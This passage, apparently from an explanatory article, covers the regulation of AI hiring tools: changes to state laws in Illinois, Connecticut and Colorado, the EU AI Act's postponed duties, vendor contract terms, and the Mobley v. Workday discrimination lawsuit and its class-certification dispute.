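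Federal agencies are giving adverse-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue under the federal employment statute, but a federal investigator is less likely to gather evidence for them. Some states have moved the other way. According to Mills, Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect.

Connecticut also no longer lets employers defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing out that software made or shaped the decision. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants in writing which tool they use, what it is for and what personal data it analyses. Vendors must supply the information for these notices, but these provisions do not require employers or vendors to measure selection rates.

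Colorado changed course the most. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced the 2024 law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. The new law also removes the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general.

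The remaining duties mostly concern information. Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Vendors must give deployers instructions for monitoring and describe the system's known limitations and risks. The word "known" may matter a great deal, because a vendor that has measured an impact ratio of 0.6 may have to disclose it to customers as a known risk, but would have nothing to disclose if it had never measured anything.

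EPIC objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the organisations most likely to use the technology and doesn't let individuals sue over violations. The exemptions are broad. The law does not cover advertising or many uses of technology for fraud prevention, so Meta's delivery of housing adverts would fall outside it, and a fraud check like DUO's might too.

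The sponsors of Colorado's new law, quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, argue that it strikes a better balance, protecting consumers without being onerous for businesses. Goodwin thinks the liability rules may lead companies to do the testing that the law no longer requires. Under these rules, the court in a discrimination case must divide fault between vendor and deployer according to how much each contributed. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and complying with the new law is no defence.

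EPIC is right that the new law gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still bring discrimination claims under older law. Goodwin's argument depends on enough of them doing so. An applicant who learns that software played a part in a rejection won't know whether it rejected women or Black applicants more often, because nobody outside the company can calculate an impact ratio without an audit or a lawsuit.

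The attorney general is unlikely to fill the gap alone. Companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the financial year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the state's legal department an extra $46,190 to implement it, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The 2024 law also faced a court challenge from xAI, an AI company, which sued in April 2026, claiming that parts of the law violated the US Constitution. The Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC notes that the new law removes many of the disputed provisions, which may make the suit pointless.

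The EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. A vendor with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. For hiring systems, the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a European applicant has to rely mainly on older equality and data protection law. The Act sets no maximum disparity, so even once the duties apply, an impact ratio of 0.5 would not automatically put a vendor in breach.

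### Contract terms

A contract can create a duty to fix a disparity where the law does not. An employer could require its vendor to hand over every applicant's score, to search for a less discriminatory alternative within 60 days if the impact ratio for any large job falls below 0.8, and to let the employer end the contract without a penalty if the search fails. The last term may matter most, since vendors in Burnat and Davidson's model did more to prevent harm when deployers could easily leave. But small employers can seldom negotiate such terms with a large vendor, and rejected applicants have no say in the contract.

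### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no audit law covers. The most important American case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The suit alleges discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

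On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws do not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin decided that the laws could cover them because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), she also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether the software discriminates.

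Workday denies that it does. The company told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The tests might answer a claim of adverse impact, depending on what they measured, but considering only job qualifications does not.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse to let applicants sue as a class over the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account based on the two filings, sets out the company's main arguments:

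- The proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and Workday made none of the hiring decisions.
- The suit concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 people in the age group, there is no evidence that any of the features ever scored them.
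- The plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. People join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the software played a part. A fair test would compare each group's selection rates at employers that use the features and employers that don't. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because nobody can calculate a selection rate for applicants over 40 without knowing applicants' ages.

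Sellers reports that court filings mention about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software. Many employers used the software without turning on any of the disputed features, so this widely quoted number is not a count of rejections by AI.

### What discovery can reveal

Even these disputed filings contain facts that New York's published audits usually lack. In *Mobley*, the parties can identify which employers turned on a feature because Workday has to hand over relevant records. The suit also covers age and disability, which New York's law leaves out. Discovery can also reach unprivileged internal emails and test results, including unpublished ones.

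But a lawsuit is a slow and incomplete way to audit a system. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judges often keep discovery material confidential to protect trade secrets and applicants' privacy, and a settlement could keep most of it from ever becoming public. Discovery also can't produce records that nobody kept, such as the missing ages.

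Auditors should test each job separately because that gives the best statistical evidence, but the results may also make it harder for applicants to sue as a class, since they must show that they have an important question in common. If a tool favours Black applicants in one job and rejects them in another, Workday can argue that each job needs its own trial. The plaintiffs could respond by adding up the shortfalls from separate jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the pymetrics data, but they would still need to know which applicants the features had scored.

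Some applicants are suing for information instead. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, allege that Eightfold, another vendor, profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. Mills describes the case as a different angle from *Mobley*. A win could help applicants see what information a vendor holds about them, but one person's score can't show how the tool treats a group.

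Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. If she splits up the group suing over age discrimination, its members could still sue individually. To show adverse impact, each would then need records of everyone else who applied for the same job, and few people could afford to get them over a single rejection.
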